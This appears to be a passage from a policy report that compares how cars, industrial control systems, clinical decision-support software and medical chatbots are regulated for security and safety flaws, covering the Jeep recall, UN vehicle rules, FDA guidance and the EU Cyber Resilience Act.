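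The mobile carrier also closed the connection that had let the researchers in. Owners didn't have to do anything, but the recall notice, *Chrysler (FCA US, LLC)*, warned that this might not cover every vehicle and did not block other routes. The software update was still necessary, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how many vehicles had received the remedy. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States.)

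| Date of report | Vehicles fixed | Share of recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Two years after Abbott released its pacemaker update, only about a quarter of its active implants had the new firmware. The Jeep update was much less frightening because a failed installation could not stop anyone's heart, and owners could install it themselves from a USB drive. Fiat Chrysler could also contact nearly all of them, listing only 2,770 vehicles, or 0.2%, as unreachable. In a later letter, *Important Safety Recall*, it told owners of certain 2014 Grand Cherokees that it had already repaired their cars, so they apparently had nothing left to do. The figures come from the company, but even if they are somewhat generous, the contrast with the implants is large.

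NHTSA had not approved the Jeep before sale. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency steps in later if it finds a defect. The recall suggests that a regulator can get a known flaw fixed without the power to keep a product off the market. But nobody outside Fiat Chrysler had to check the design before the company sold 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles.

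### Type approval under UN Regulations 155 and 156

Many other countries, including EU members, Britain and Japan, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity part of that approval. Its original text dates from 2020, five years after the Jeep attack, though the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted it.

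A carmaker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (its processes for finding and handling risks), and then approval for each vehicle type. The authority "shall refuse" approval if, for example, the maker has not assessed the risks exhaustively, protected the vehicle against the ones it found, or tested its defences sufficiently. The authority must also test a vehicle, itself or with the maker, focusing on the highest risks. FDA reviewers, by contrast, work largely from the manufacturer's documents.

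The certificate lasts at most three years and must then be renewed, whereas section 524B requires no regular renewal. The maker must monitor its vehicles on the road, report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work, and fix serious flaws within a "reasonable timeframe". That deadline is as vague as those in section 524B, but enforcement is stronger because the authority can withdraw the certificate if the maker's reports or response are inadequate, and the maker can then lose its approvals.

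These duties continue until the last vehicle of a type is off the road, which would be an attractive rule for legacy medical devices. It is less clear how an authority can enforce them once the maker has stopped production and no longer needs the approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for guidance on the legal basis for such duties. The company certificate partly solves the enforcement problem, because a maker that neglected its old cars could lose the certificate it needs to sell new ones.

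Under Regulation 155, responsibility stays with the vehicle manufacturer. Only the manufacturer can obtain approval, and it has to identify risks from its suppliers and pass security requirements on to them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. A device maker that builds on another company's foundation model is in a similar position, although it may have far less influence over the AI developer than a carmaker has over a parts supplier.

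UN Regulation 156 treats software updates in much the same way. The maker needs a certified system for managing them, and if an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. A car can enter a safe state by not starting, which isn't an option for a pacemaker.

No one seems to have published a test of whether these rules have made cars harder to attack. Comparing American cars with European ones might not settle the question, because a company that sells the same model in both markets has to meet Regulation 155 anyway.

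### Industrial plants and the cost of stopping

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as opening a dam's gates or closing a factory's valves. CISA publishes advisories on flaws in this technology, as it does for medical devices. Most of this equipment has had no review like the FDA's, and the plant's operator usually decides when to install a patch.

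Operators often have a good reason to delay patches. Suppose a chemical plant loses $300,000 for each day it is shut, and must shut for a day to install and test each patch. Patching every month would cost $3.6 million a year. Saving the patches for the annual maintenance shutdown might cost almost nothing extra, but if flaws become public at random times, each one stays unpatched for six months on average while attackers can read the advisory. The operator can restrict network access in the meantime, as a hospital does with an old scanner.

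AI makes this equipment more complicated. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published jointly in December, says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies note that operators typically use language models on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery.

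Most of their advice concerns what surrounds the model. Operators should:

- send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's network
- limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control
- keep staff able to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine.

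The agencies also recommend comparing false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 generators will fail within a month. A model catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the 990 healthy ones, or about 50. Only about 15% of its alarms (nine of 59) are real, so operators may start to ignore them.

The agencies suggest that buyers' contracts require a software bill of materials, details of where any AI model runs, and a way to turn AI features off. They also want the vendor to tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond ordinary vulnerability disclosure because it covers errors that no attacker caused.

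All of this is voluntary. Language models have improved a lot since the agencies wrote it, so some of their concern about invented answers may be out of date. Better accuracy alone wouldn't resolve their other objections, which are that an operator may be unable to trace why a model made a decision and that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing.

### Decision support that escapes device law

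In December 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains where the agency draws the line. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
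3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but continuous readings from a glucose monitor form a pattern. NightDrip, the hypothetical insulin system, would therefore fail the first condition, and it also acts without a nurse.

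Software that gives only one specific recommendation fails the third condition. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device law against it. The agency's examples show how a small change can bring a product back under its oversight:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device law | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
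| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |

Speaking for the FDA in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency matters because people tend to rely too much on automated advice, especially when they have no time to check it. They also confirm that software that raises a sepsis alarm remains a device.

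Whether software counts as a device depends more on the kind of data it uses and the time available than on how much harm a mistake could do. A program that measures a nodule on an X-ray is a device, while a language model that reads a patient's notes and recommends an antibiotic may not be. If it is not a device, section 524B would not apply, even though an attacker could hide instructions in those notes.

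A language model may have trouble meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends describing the data and validation behind the recommendations in enough detail for a clinician to judge them, but developers of generative models typically don't know everything in their training data. Linking each recommendation to a published guideline would help if the clinician has time to read it.

### General chatbots

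The exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA says software that makes such recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, though the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk functions. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, a general chatbot usually falls outside the definition because of its intended use, but its developer's marketing can change that. Two products built on the same model could therefore give a patient the same wrong dose, with only one subject to FDA review.

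The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA's plans for generative AI to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. This is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong dose because of such software.

Other laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, for instance by exaggerating what a chatbot can do, and injured users can sue. States have added narrower rules. In 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, and California passed a law against AI products that imply they hold a healthcare licence. These laws can punish or deter a company, but none requires a developer to show, before people use its chatbot, how often it gives dangerous advice.

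### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software in general. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities attackers are already exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The full requirements take effect in December 2027.

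The EU Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, type-approved vehicles and certified aviation products because other EU laws already cover their security. According to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers a wellness tracker but not a certified medical device. It generally covers industrial controllers, so their makers will face binding duties in the EU that they have mostly not had before.

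Older products are largely exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them after the full rules begin. The reporting duty is an exception. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the duty applies to products of any age, even after support ends, although makers needn't search old products for flaws. A maker may therefore have to report an attack on a product it no longer has to patch.

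The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software and the remote data processing it depends on, according to *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* by the law firm CMS. A downloadable chatbot app and its servers would probably qualify. Because the Act deals with security, it could cover an attack that exposes patients' conversations, but it would not cover a wrong dose given in reply to an ordinary question. The EU AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

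### Which preconditions are present?

| Setting | Gate before sale | Responsible maker | List of users | Way to deliver fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Yes, for most moderate- and high-risk devices | Yes | Partial: hospitals' inventories are often incomplete | Partial: many fixes need a hospital or clinic |
| Cars under UN rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, through registration | Yes: dealers or remote updates |
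| Cars in the US | No | Yes | Yes, through registration | Yes: dealers, USB drives or remote updates |
| Industrial control systems | Mostly no | Shared with the plant's operator | Partial: vendors may sell through other firms | Partial: patches wait for a shutdown |
| Exempt decision support | No | Vendor, mainly through contracts | Usually: hospitals are customers | Usually: the vendor can update the software |
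| General chatbots | No | Developer, but not for a medical use | Partial: accounts don't show who relied on medical advice | Yes if the developer hosts the model, but fixes may be incomplete |

Publishing a flaw in industrial plant equipment isn't enough to get it fixed when the person who has to install the fix loses money by doing so. With American cars, once a flaw is known, a recall power, a company responsible for the repair and good records of owners' addresses can do much of what requiring approval before sale would do.

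A chatbot developer can deliver an update even more easily than a carmaker, since it can change a hosted model for everyone in an afternoon. Warning people who have already received bad advice is much harder. Fiat Chrysler could write to every registered owner of an affected Jeep, but to find everyone who had been told the wrong dose of a drug, a chatbot developer would have to search users' private health conversations. Some of those users may have no account or may have deleted the conversation.

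One demonstration also made the Jeep's flaw unmistakable, while a chatbot's occasional wrong dose is much easier to miss. A recall power is little use until somebody has measured the error, and no health regulator requires anyone to measure it for general chatbots, before or after release.
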